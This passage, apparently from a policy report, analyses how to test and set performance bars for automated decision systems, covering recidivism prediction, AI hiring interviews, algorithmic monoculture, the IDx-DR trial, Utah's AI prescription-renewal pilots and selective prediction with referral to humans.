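In the same year, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published a study that seemed to support the opposite conclusion. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) compared the predictions of 400 people recruited online with those of COMPAS, the tool at the centre of the dispute about Florida defendants. Each volunteer read short descriptions of 50 defendants, which included their age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years.

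| Predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Average volunteer | 62% |
| COMPAS | 65% |
| Formula using age and number of previous convictions | 67% |
| Majority vote of 20 volunteers | 67% |

COMPAS was more accurate than the average volunteer and slightly less accurate than a vote among volunteers. With 1,000 defendants in the experiment, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The comparison with the formula is more damaging, because a court gains little from a commercial product that isn't clearly more accurate than a simple calculation from two facts, whichever humans it outperforms.

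The study is weaker evidence about judges. The volunteers received only a few facts, all relevant, and learned after every prediction whether they had been right. A judge hears a lot of irrelevant detail in a hearing and may never find out what happened to the defendant.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested how much this mattered in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They got nearly the same result under the original conditions. On three other datasets, the algorithms did better than the volunteers, especially when the volunteers received no feedback. The algorithms also did better when both had more facts about each defendant, perhaps because people struggle to weigh many facts at once.

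One comparison tested volunteers against the COMPAS software on predicting violent reoffending, which only about one defendant in nine went on to commit. Volunteers without feedback were right about 60% of the time and COMPAS about 89%, but a person who predicted no violence from anyone would also have scored about 89%. The volunteers had mostly failed to realise how rare violence was. Telling them the base rate might have closed much of the gap, so a fair human baseline should include people who know it.

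### AI interviewers and human decisions

Recent experiments have tested AI that conducts interviews rather than predicts outcomes. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment company randomly assigned applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The main results compare the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or to the AI, according to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

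The AI only asked the interview questions. Human recruiters made every hiring decision by listening to or reading the interview afterwards, looking at the applicant's scores on a standardised test, and judging whether the applicant was good enough.

Applicants whom the AI interviewed got a job offer 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for the others. They were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse on interview quality, offers and retention.

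Recruiters could have made more offers because they had become less choosy, so the increase alone doesn't show an improvement. They did give AI-interviewed applicants higher scores, mostly by rating more of them medium instead of low. Better evidence is that, among applicants who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month, so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to weaker people. In a later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that hired workers' productivity did not fall.

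They attribute the gains to consistency. The AI's interviews varied less than the recruiters' but still responded to what each applicant said, and they drew out more information relevant to hiring. This fits the older research, except that here the noise comes from how interviewers collect information as well as how they combine it.

The study has two limitations. Recruiters reviewed interviews that they or the AI had conducted, never a colleague's, so part of the difference could come from judging someone else's interview. And a month's employment is a low standard for good work, though the company uses it. The paper discloses that Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study finished.

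About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in 7% of cases. But when applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI, and 3.3% of applicants reported gender discrimination with the AI, compared with 6% with recruiters.

In a follow-up, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi study how applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to pick the AI, so employers can learn something about applicants from their choice. In the researchers' model, summarised in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, employers that use this information hire more accurately, but weaker applicants end up worse off than if interviewers were assigned at random. When applicants choose their own interviewer, the AI and the recruiters also see different kinds of applicants, so testers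 can't tell which interviewer is better by comparing the success rates of their hires.

Another experiment gave software more influence. In *Better Together* (2025), about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer post went through either ordinary CV screening or an AI-led video interview before a final interview with a person. Those who reached the final interview through the AI interview passed it more often, by about 20 percentage points after adjustment, and the final interviewers didn't know how anyone had been screened. The gain is large, but CV screening is a weak baseline, and the study measured the final interviewers' opinions rather than performance in the job.

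Together, the two experiments make a fair case for letting AI conduct interviews. They don't justify removing the human decision-makers, because people still made the final hiring decisions in both.

### One judge for everyone

A system that beats every recruiter at one company may still be a bad replacement for recruiters everywhere. If many employers share the same program, it can reject the same suitable person at each of them.

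In the hiring example, a suitable applicant has a 29% chance of getting a job through a selection method with a validity of .42. Suppose five employers use this method and each makes one round of offers. If their decisions are independent, the applicant has an 82% chance of at least one offer. If all five use the same scores and cut-off, the chance stays at 29%, even though each employer's decisions are as accurate as before.

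That contrast is too stark, for two reasons. First, nobody can accept five jobs, so employers sharing a model would have to keep making offers further down the same list until they had filled their posts. About the same number of people would be hired, but anyone the model wrongly ranked last would be at the bottom for every employer. Second, human decisions are not independent either, because recruiters share prejudices as well as sound judgment.

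We know only partly how much human decision-makers share the same biases. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of that gap, so the disadvantage depended considerably on where a person applied. If all the companies used a single model with the same bias, applicants would face that bias wherever they applied.

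Evidence that models share errors is growing. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems that performed the same task and found that all of them failed on some people's data. Improvements to one system rarely helped those people. Buying from different vendors may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, which suggests that requiring higher accuracy could make different systems more likely to reject the same people.

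Shared errors can also harm employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two employers can make worse hires overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either employer's own judgement. Once one employer has hired the top candidate, the other must hire the next person on the same list, which contains the same mistakes, whereas a separate judge would add new evidence about the remaining candidates. The result holds only if the algorithm's advantage is modest, since sharing a near-perfect ranking would do little harm.

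*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) models a large job market in which employers share an algorithm. Employers generally choose less suitable people as a result, but more of the applicants who get jobs get their first choice. Sharing an algorithm also reduces the advantage of people who can send many applications, because the same algorithm judges each one. Some applicants may therefore prefer a shared algorithm, such as those who value one good chance at a favourite employer.

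Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, suggest adding some randomness to such decisions so that the same people don't always lose. A lottery among applicants near the cut-off would barely affect the quality of an employer's hires, because those just above and just below it are about equally likely to do the job well. It would not help a suitable person whom every model scores far below the cut-off.

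One model's wide reach is also a good reason to demand more of software than of a person. Fisher and Howardson (2022), in *Held to a Higher Standard?*, observe that a single death during a self-driving car test in 2018 set the technology back, although crashes had killed more than 35,000 people in the United States the year before. They argue that people judge AI in hiring just as unevenly. Some of this may be prejudice against machines, but a blind spot in a popular model can affect applicants across an entire occupation, rather than only those whom one recruiter sees.

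No single employer can measure how many suitable people are rejected everywhere, because it doesn't know whom its competitors rejected. A regulator could, by running the same applications through the leading products and counting the suitable people whom every product rejects. It could then do the same with an equal number of human recruiters working separately and compare the two counts. Products that are more accurate than recruiters on average could still do worse on this test.

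## How much testing shows that the bar is met

A performance bar sets how accurate a system must be across everyone it will assess, but a test covers only a sample of those people. A system that gets 90 of 100 test cases right may be right 90% of the time in the long run, or it may be right only 85% of the time and have scored higher by chance. So whoever sets the bar has to decide how much doubt to accept, as well as what score to require.

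### What a sample can prove

A confidence interval puts a number on this doubt. It is a range of true rates that fit the test result, and researchers usually calculate it so that the range would contain the true rate in 95 tests out of 100. For most results, the interval extends on either side of the observed rate by about:

margin = 2 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of cases. If a system gets 90 out of 100 cases right, the margin is 6 percentage points, so its true accuracy is probably between 84% and 96%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

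Only the relevant cases count towards *n*. If the benefits office tests its software on 10,000 claimants, of whom 9,900 are honest, a measured specificity of 95% is accurate to within half a percentage point. But only 100 of the claimants are frauds, so a measured sensitivity of 95% could be off by more than four points.

The margin-of-error formula fails when a system makes no errors in testing, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3 ÷ *n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 250 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%.

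The rule also gives the number of test cases needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below a chosen limit. The table lists these numbers.

| Limit on the error rate | If the test finds no errors | If it finds one | If it finds two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 cases | 475 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

For nine in ten of its accusations to be right, the benefits office's software can wrongly flag no more than one honest claimant in 900. To show that the software meets this rate, the office would have to run it on 2,700 honest claimants without a single false accusation. An office with 10,000 claimants could do this, provided somebody can establish that those 2,700 are honest.

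### A minimum fixed in advance

The best-known autonomous system to pass a formal test is IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. After a trial in 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it for use without a clinician interpreting the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

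Patients who test positive go to an eye specialist, who can correct a false alarm, but no specialist checks a negative result. The trial's designers therefore treated sensitivity as the measure of safety.

Researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded those by majority vote without seeing the software's results. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild eye disease. The software detected 173 of them and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621.

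The published percentages, which come from a statistical model, differ slightly from these raw counts.

| | Result | 95% interval | Published endpoint | Rate the trial had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% | 75% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

The paper's abstract reports that the system exceeded its endpoints of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. But the trial did not prove that sensitivity was at least 85%, because the interval reaches down to 81.8%. According to the methods section, the trial tested whether sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, and it counted as a success only if the data ruled out both of these lower figures. The published endpoints were the performance the designers hoped for when they worked out how many patients to enrol.

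The trial showed that sensitivity was above 75%, and its best estimate was 87%. The specificity result is stronger because its whole confidence interval lies above even the higher figure.

The trial had good reason to use two figures, 75% and 85%, because a system whose true sensitivity is exactly 85% can almost never prove that it is better than 85%, however large the test. The designers planned for at least 149 patients with the disease. With that number, a system with a true sensitivity of 85% had about an 85% chance of passing on sensitivity, one at 80% had about a one in four chance, and one at 75% had a 2.5% chance. To prove a sensitivity above 85% with a result of 87.2%, the trial would have needed 900 to 1,000 patients with the disease, or around 4,000 participants in all.

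A regulator that sets a bar of 85% should state whether the system must score 85% on the test or the test must show that the system is better than 85%, because these are very different demands.

The paper says less about why the designers chose these numbers. It attributes the higher pair to expected enrolment and regulatory requirements, and says the FDA advised on the endpoints. It doesn't derive the numbers by weighing the harm of missing the disease against the harm of a needless referral. It does cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes caught 33%, 34% and 73% of disease by the same grading standard. A proven minimum of 75% is slightly better than the best of these, and fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. The minimum looks reasonable on those grounds, though the paper doesn't give them as the reason.

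### What made the trial convincing

IDx, the company that makes the software, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder. The design limited how much either could influence the result. A separate company locked the software before the trial and kept the results from IDx until the end. Nobody analysed the data early, which would have let a company keep testing until the results happened to look good and then stop.

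The researchers also checked whether the system met the bar only because some data were missing. Forty patients had no expert grading. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%, which is still entirely above 75%.

Testing in ordinary clinics mattered as much as the statistics. An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. In the clinics, where newly trained staff took the photographs and the reference standard was more demanding, sensitivity was ten percentage points lower. A larger laboratory test would not have shown this drop, because a confidence interval accounts only for chance in which cases are sampled and assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones.

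Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people whose blood sugar was poorly controlled, because too few participants had the disease. They adjusted the specificity figure to allow for the change in recruitment. When a condition is uncommon, seeking out people who are likely to have it makes it possible to measure sensitivity with fewer participants. The benefits office could do the same by adding proven fraud cases to its test.

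The trial was too small to show much about particular groups. It found no significant difference in sensitivity by sex, race or age, but in a group with 50 diseased patients the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. If the bar applies to each group separately, testing needs to include enough cases from each.

### Release in stages

Utah has taken another approach, in which a system starts under full supervision and may work more independently once it has performed well. A state office can suspend licensing rules for a company for 12 months while it gathers evidence. The Utah Department of Commerce has published the main terms for Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

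1. For the first 250 requests, a doctor reviews each case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time.
2. For the next 1,000, doctors review the cases afterwards, and the agreement rate must be above 99%.
3. After that, doctors review a random sample each month.

These are numerical thresholds that a company can fail to meet, which most rules on automated decisions lack. But meeting them proves less than it seems to.

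To agree on more than 98% of 250 cases, the AI can disagree on at most four. Four disagreements are 1.6% of the cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to about 4%, so the AI could pass even if its true rate of disagreement were twice what the bar allows. The next table shows how likely a system is to pass each stage.

| True rate of disagreement | Passes the first stage (at most 4 in 250) | Passes the second (at most 9 in 1,000) |
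|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Practically never |
| 4% | 3% | Practically never |

A system with a 2% disagreement rate doesn't meet the first bar, yet it passes the test 44% of the time. If the company could test it again on another 250 requests, the chance of passing at least once would rise to more than two in three.

The second stage is much harder to pass by luck, but the doctor reviews its prescriptions after they have gone to the pharmacy. The AI is therefore already deciding unaided, or very nearly, in this stage, and it was allowed to do so on the evidence of the first 250 cases.

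Agreement rates also mix trivial disagreements with dangerous ones. Suppose the doctors find no serious errors in the first stage. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 120 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. If they found none in either stage, the limit would fall to 0.24%, or 24 in 10,000. Whether that is low enough depends on what the errors do to people, and it is too high for errors that could kill someone.

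Another problem is that, if doctors rarely refuse a renewal, software could pass without ever spotting a patient who should not have the drug. Suppose doctors would refuse only one request in 200. Software that renewed everything would then disagree with them 0.5% of the time, and the top row of the table shows that it would very probably pass both stages. Legion's AI must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, but 250 ordinary requests may include very few such patients. The IDx-DR trial dealt with a scarcity of ill patients by recruiting more people likely to be ill. Utah could send in trained test patients who mention a new pregnancy or a dangerous symptom, and count how many the AI catches.

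### Doctronic's contract

Utah's first agreement of this kind set no pass marks. It covers Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The patient photographs an old label or pill bottle, the system checks a national record of prescriptions, and the AI asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

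Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals in advance and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. From then on they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The contract says Doctronic will measure how many requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The second stage adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and the third adds customer satisfaction and speed. The contract calls these measures "benchmarks" but sets no figure for any of them. The state can end the agreement at any time, but nobody outside the office could have known beforehand which results would count as failure. It is also easier to call an agreement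 rate of 91% acceptable after seeing it than before.

The first stage has 250 patients for about 190 drugs, little more than one patient per drug, so it could miss a fault that affects a single uncommon drug. The monthly samples can also miss rare faults. If the service issues 2,000 renewals a month and 20 are seriously wrong, a 5% sample would miss all 20 about one month in three, and a 10% sample about one month in eight.

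Doctronic's proposal did include some evidence from before the launch, a study comparing its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Those patients had new complaints, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the AI can judge whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

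### The first five months

The pilot began in January 2026, and the state published its first results in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI proposed renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those proposals. In the remaining 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to doctors, who agreed with that decision in 69% of them and called it overly cautious in 31%.

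The results are easier to compare as numbers of requests.

| Of every 1,000 requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposed renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| **Total** | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

The doctors agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases. If "overly cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the prescription, software that renewed everything would have matched the doctors in 742 cases, or 74%. So the AI did some useful sorting, since the doctors would have renewed 91% of the prescriptions it proposed renewing and only 31% of those it held back.

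The sample was small. Even if it contained 250 cases, it would have included only 180 proposed renewals, and the 91% would have a margin of error of about four points either way.

A higher figure of 97% has also circulated. When the first doctor didn't approve a proposed renewal, a second doctor reviewed it, and in 97% of all cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This procedure can only raise the score, because no second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved. Suppose second doctors had reviewed every proposal and objected to 9% of them, as the first doctors did. Since both doctors objected to 3%, at least one would have objected to 15%, and both would have approved only 85%.

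The second reading shows that some of the objections, but not all, were a matter of taste. If each doctor had objected to a random 9% of cases, two doctors would both have objected to fewer than 1%, but they both objected to 3%.

Doctronic's AI would have failed Legion's standard of more than 98% on either figure. Legion's range of drugs is narrower, which may make agreement easier, but the contrast shows how much depended on whether the state set a numerical standard.

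### Why agreement with the company's doctors is weak evidence

The figures came from doctors who work for Doctronic and decide what counts as a disagreement. They may have been honest, but the company benefits if the pilot advances. In the IDx-DR trial, by contrast, the company had no access to the results until the end.

Doctronic's doctors also review a decision the AI has already proposed, whereas the IDx-DR readers graded each eye without knowing the software's answer. People tend to go along with a computer's suggestion, which researchers call automation bias. The agreement rate would be more trustworthy, and probably lower, if the doctors decided before seeing the AI's answer.

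Most seriously, the doctors judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about something, or the patient forgot to mention it, the doctor would usually miss it too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full medical record may contain that the national prescription record does not: recent blood tests, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis of kidney disease or bipolar disorder, a pregnancy, or a note that another doctor stopped the drug. The AI and the doctor could agree in every case and both be wrong about every patient whose record contains something like this, just as Michigan's staff and computer were both misled by averaged wages.

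Reviewing more cases would not fix this, because ten thousand reviews of the same incomplete information would give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Finding the missed cases requires either getting fuller records for at least a sample of patients or following them up to see who came to harm.

The State of Utah makes a better argument in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the licensing board, which report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Doctors differ in how cautious they are, so the AI can't be expected to agree perfectly with any one of them. But if two doctors agree only about nine times in ten on cases like these, a doctor would also fail a 98% bar. If a system then scored 99%, its cases might have been easy, or its reviewers might have stopped checking carefully.

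The safety record has a similar weakness. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious incidents and some disagreements, which Doctronic had rated no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". But doctors had checked every renewal before it went out, so the record can't show how the AI would do alone.

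### The dispute with the doctors

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on doctors' licences, learned of the pilot after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that every prescription renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on the wrong treatment for years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

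The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They said the AI would have to show "consistent safety" before moving to the second stage, but again gave no figure. They also invited the board to examine the agreement rates.

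The reply is a sound defence of the first stage, but it doesn't answer the board's worry about the later stages, because those stages remove the safeguard it relies on.

In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, wrote to the licensing board that agreement rates alone do not show that a tool is safe to use on its own. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors or works less well for underserved groups, and it urged the board to oppose unaided renewals until such evidence exists.

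The state's strongest counterargument, made in its May memorandum, is that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. Covering doctors work through queues of requests, telehealth services renew drugs for people whose records they have never seen, and pharmacists in most states can issue an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. Requiring the AI to work from full medical records would hold it to a standard that several existing services don't meet. The memorandum also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed, so delay could lead to deaths too.

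Both points are reasonable, but the memorandum concedes that pharmacists and emergency doctors have other sources of information, such as an in-person conversation or a physical examination, and that missing records matter most for long-term illness. The argument from delay is weaker than it seems, because patients already get their renewals through the service during the first stage. Extending that stage mainly takes up more of doctors' time. More is lost by waiting if the AI would eventually serve far more people than doctors could check, but the state said in its three-month update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

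The criticism changed the pilot. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and requiring screening questions about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots. The state later reported in its slides that one drug had come off the list and an independent evaluation had begun. The state and the board have also set up a joint working group.

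### Where the pilots stood in late 2026

Seven months after launch, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage, so its AI had not yet renewed prescriptions unaided. In July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Fierce Healthcare describes the next stage as a check on 10% of cases, but the contract requires doctors to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals. If doctors checked only 100 of those cases and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be 3%. If they checked all 1,000 and found none, it could still be 0.3%.

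Doctronic's co-founder has also said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of its referrals too cautious. The agreement rates from the first five months would not automatically apply to the retuned version. The state, by contrast, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

The FDA, which helped design the endpoints for IDx-DR, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state's standards are therefore the main ones these systems have to meet.

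In October, Utah added three pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports. In the acne pilot, an app made by Nolla Health scans the patient's face and chooses among eight treatments. Doctors review the first 100 prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, and then at least 10% each month, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026).

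If the system made no serious errors in 100 cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be 3%. A smaller test is defensible here because the treatments are creams and similar products, and the company says their only side effects are irritation and dryness. Mistaking a serious skin condition for acne would be more worrying. That error would be rare, so testing the system on 100 ordinary patients would be almost useless for measuring how often it happens. Photographs of known cases of serious skin conditions would be a far better test.

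Utah is considering about 40 more proposals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*, a panel of clinicians and researchers, helps write the standards of evidence for them. The longer-term models the state has presented to the licensing board include a framework of structured, monitored clinical trials. Depending on the details, this framework could require developers to prove that their AI meets a minimum standard and to use judges who don't know the AI's answer, as the IDx-DR trial did and Doctronic's first stage did not.

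## Letting the system pass hard cases to a person

A system doesn't have to decide every case. Doctronic's AI passed 28% of prescription requests to doctors. A benefits office could let software settle the clear cases and send the rest to an investigator. Researchers call this selective prediction, and they use "coverage" to mean the share of cases the system decides itself.

### When a referral is worth its cost

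In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for choosing which cases to refer. Suppose a mistake costs 1, a correct decision costs nothing and a referral costs *c*. If the system's preferred answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected cost of deciding is 1 − *q*. Referring the case is cheaper when:

1 − *q* > *c*, which means *q* < 1 − *c*

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a referral is a fifth as bad as a mistake. The system should then decide only when it is more than 80% sure of one of the two answers. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), referral makes sense only if it is less than half as bad as a mistake, because otherwise it would be better to guess.

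The rule needs a small change when the two kinds of mistake do unequal harm. Suppose that wrongly stopping a benefit does $9,000 of harm, missing a fraud costs $1,000 and an investigation costs $100. If *p* is the probability that a claimant committed fraud, the office has three options:

- Stopping the benefit has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $9,000.
- Leaving the claimant alone has an expected cost of *p* × $1,000.
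- Referring the case costs $100.

Referral is cheapest whenever *p* is between 10% and 98.9%. Having an investigator therefore raises the standard for an unaided accusation from 90% to about 99%.

This calculation assumes that the investigator is always right, but the expected harm of a referral has to include the investigator's mistakes. If the investigator gets 5% of cases wrong, whether the claimant is honest or not, referral does the least expected harm only when the chance of dishonesty is between about 39% and 98%. Below 39%, leaving people alone does less expected harm, because referral would expose so many honest claimants to an investigation that could wrongly find against them.

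### Coverage against error

The next table sorts 1,000 cases from an invented system by how confident the system is in its answer. The last two columns of each row show what happens if the system decides the cases in that row and every row above it, and refers the rest to a person.

| Confidence | Cases | Mistakes | Coverage | Error rate in decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 4 | 40% | 1.0% |
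| 95% | 300 | 15 | 70% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 90% | 6.6% |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 100% | 9.9% |

If a referral is a tenth as bad as a mistake, then under Chow's rule the system refers every case below 90% confidence, which is 300 cases. The 19 remaining mistakes and 300 referrals are together as bad as 49 mistakes. Letting the system decide every case would be as bad as 99 mistakes, and referring every case would be as bad as 100.

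The same software's error rate drops from 9.9% to 2.7% because it now decides only the easier cases. A vendor could meet almost any limit on errors by referring enough cases to a person. A standard for such a system therefore needs to set a minimum share of cases that the system must decide itself, as well as a maximum error rate. It should also count the mistakes that people make in the referred cases.

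Real systems can show the same pattern. *Chinese Decision* (2026) tested three small language models that attach a probability to each decision. When the models declined the 20% of decisions they were least confident in, they got between 92.5% and 94.7% of the rest right. When they declined half, they got more than 99.3% of the rest right.

### When the confidence is wrong

Chow's rule works only if the probabilities are right. A system is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and likewise at every other level. *LoMASA* (2026) notes that neural networks are often poorly calibrated, and that language models tend to be overconfident when they state their confidence in words.

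Suppose the system in the table assigns 92% confidence to the 200 cases in the third row but still gets only 80% of them right. Under Chow's rule, it would then decide these cases itself. Its mistakes would rise from 19 to 59, and no one could detect the problem from its output alone.

Good calibration isn't enough either, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) points out. The system in the table gets 90.1% of all cases right. If it gave every case a confidence of 90.1%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the office couldn't tell which cases to refer. Selective prediction depends on giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. In *Chinese Decision*, the largest model did this best, even though its calibration was worse.

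If a model overstates its confidence, an office can use its own test results to set the threshold instead of taking the stated confidence at face value. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) sets out one such method, which adjusts the model's stated confidence using questions with known answers, then picks a threshold with a statistical limit on the error rate. The test must still include enough cases, not counting those the system refers to a person.

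A single threshold can also treat groups differently. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of African languages, cites work by Yao and colleagues in which one threshold accepted English requests more often than requests in other languages. At a benefits office, speakers of other languages could then wait longer for decisions than English speakers.

No confidence threshold will catch every mistake, because software that relies on faulty records, as Michigan's did, can give a wrong answer a high confidence score. An office can find these mistakes only by checking a random sample of the decisions that the system did not refer to a person.

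### A test with automated interviews

In hiring, a case may be hard because the applicant's answer leaves something out. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, argues that software should not treat missing evidence of a skill as evidence that the applicant lacks it. The study compared four ways for a language model to choose whether to advance an applicant, reject them or defer the decision.

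1. **Scores only.** The model scores each answer from 1 to 4 on three criteria. A high average advances the applicant, a low one rejects them, and anything in between leads to a deferral.
2. **Evidence.** The model judges whether the answer gives positive, negative or insufficient evidence on each criterion.
3. **Evidence and quotations.** A program also checks that the words the model quotes really appear in the answer.
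4. **Evidence, quotations and stability.** The model also assesses two rewordings of the same answer. Unless all three versions lead to the same decision, it defers all of them.

The final test used 216 invented answers to questions for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations.

| Method | Coverage | Disagreement with the reference | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 71.30% | 3 of 154, or 1.95% | 62 |
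| Evidence | 92.59% | 9 of 200, or 4.50% | 16 |
| Evidence and quotations | 90.28% | 8 of 195, or 4.10% | 21 |
| Evidence, quotations and stability | 85.19% | 7 of 184, or 3.80% | 32 |

The stability check deferred 11 answers that the method without it had decided, and ten of those 11 decisions had agreed with the reference. All ten came from sets in which the model advanced two versions of an answer and deferred the third.

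Only eight of the 195 decisions disagreed with the reference to begin with, so almost any check would have mostly deferred good decisions. A random choice of 11 would probably have caught none of the eight. In an earlier round with more disagreements, the check deferred 26 decisions, 11 of which had disagreed with the reference.

Weighing referrals against mistakes, as Chow does, gives a better way to compare the methods. If every disagreement is a mistake and reviewers make none, scores alone work best when a referral is less than about an eighth as bad as a mistake. The plain evidence method works best when a referral is more than a fifth as bad, and the quotation check works best in between. The full method is never the best. These rankings depend on differences of one or two answers, so another test could easily change them.

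The references are the study's main weakness. AI produced nearly all of them, no independent experts checked them, and the same family of models wrote the answers and most of the references. A low disagreement rate may therefore mean only that related models judge alike. The 216 answers also came from 24 scenarios, so they provide less information than answers about 216 separate applicants would. The study can't show whether any method picks better employees or treats groups fairly. It also didn't test what happens after a deferral. Alsayed warns that deferring a case is not the same as effective human oversight.

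The evidence method mainly erred by making a decision when it should have asked for more information. Seven of its nine disagreements with the reference involved answers written to leave out necessary information, and it disagreed on 12% of its decisions about those answers. It had no disagreements on the answers written to be complete and good.

### Asking a person about part of a case

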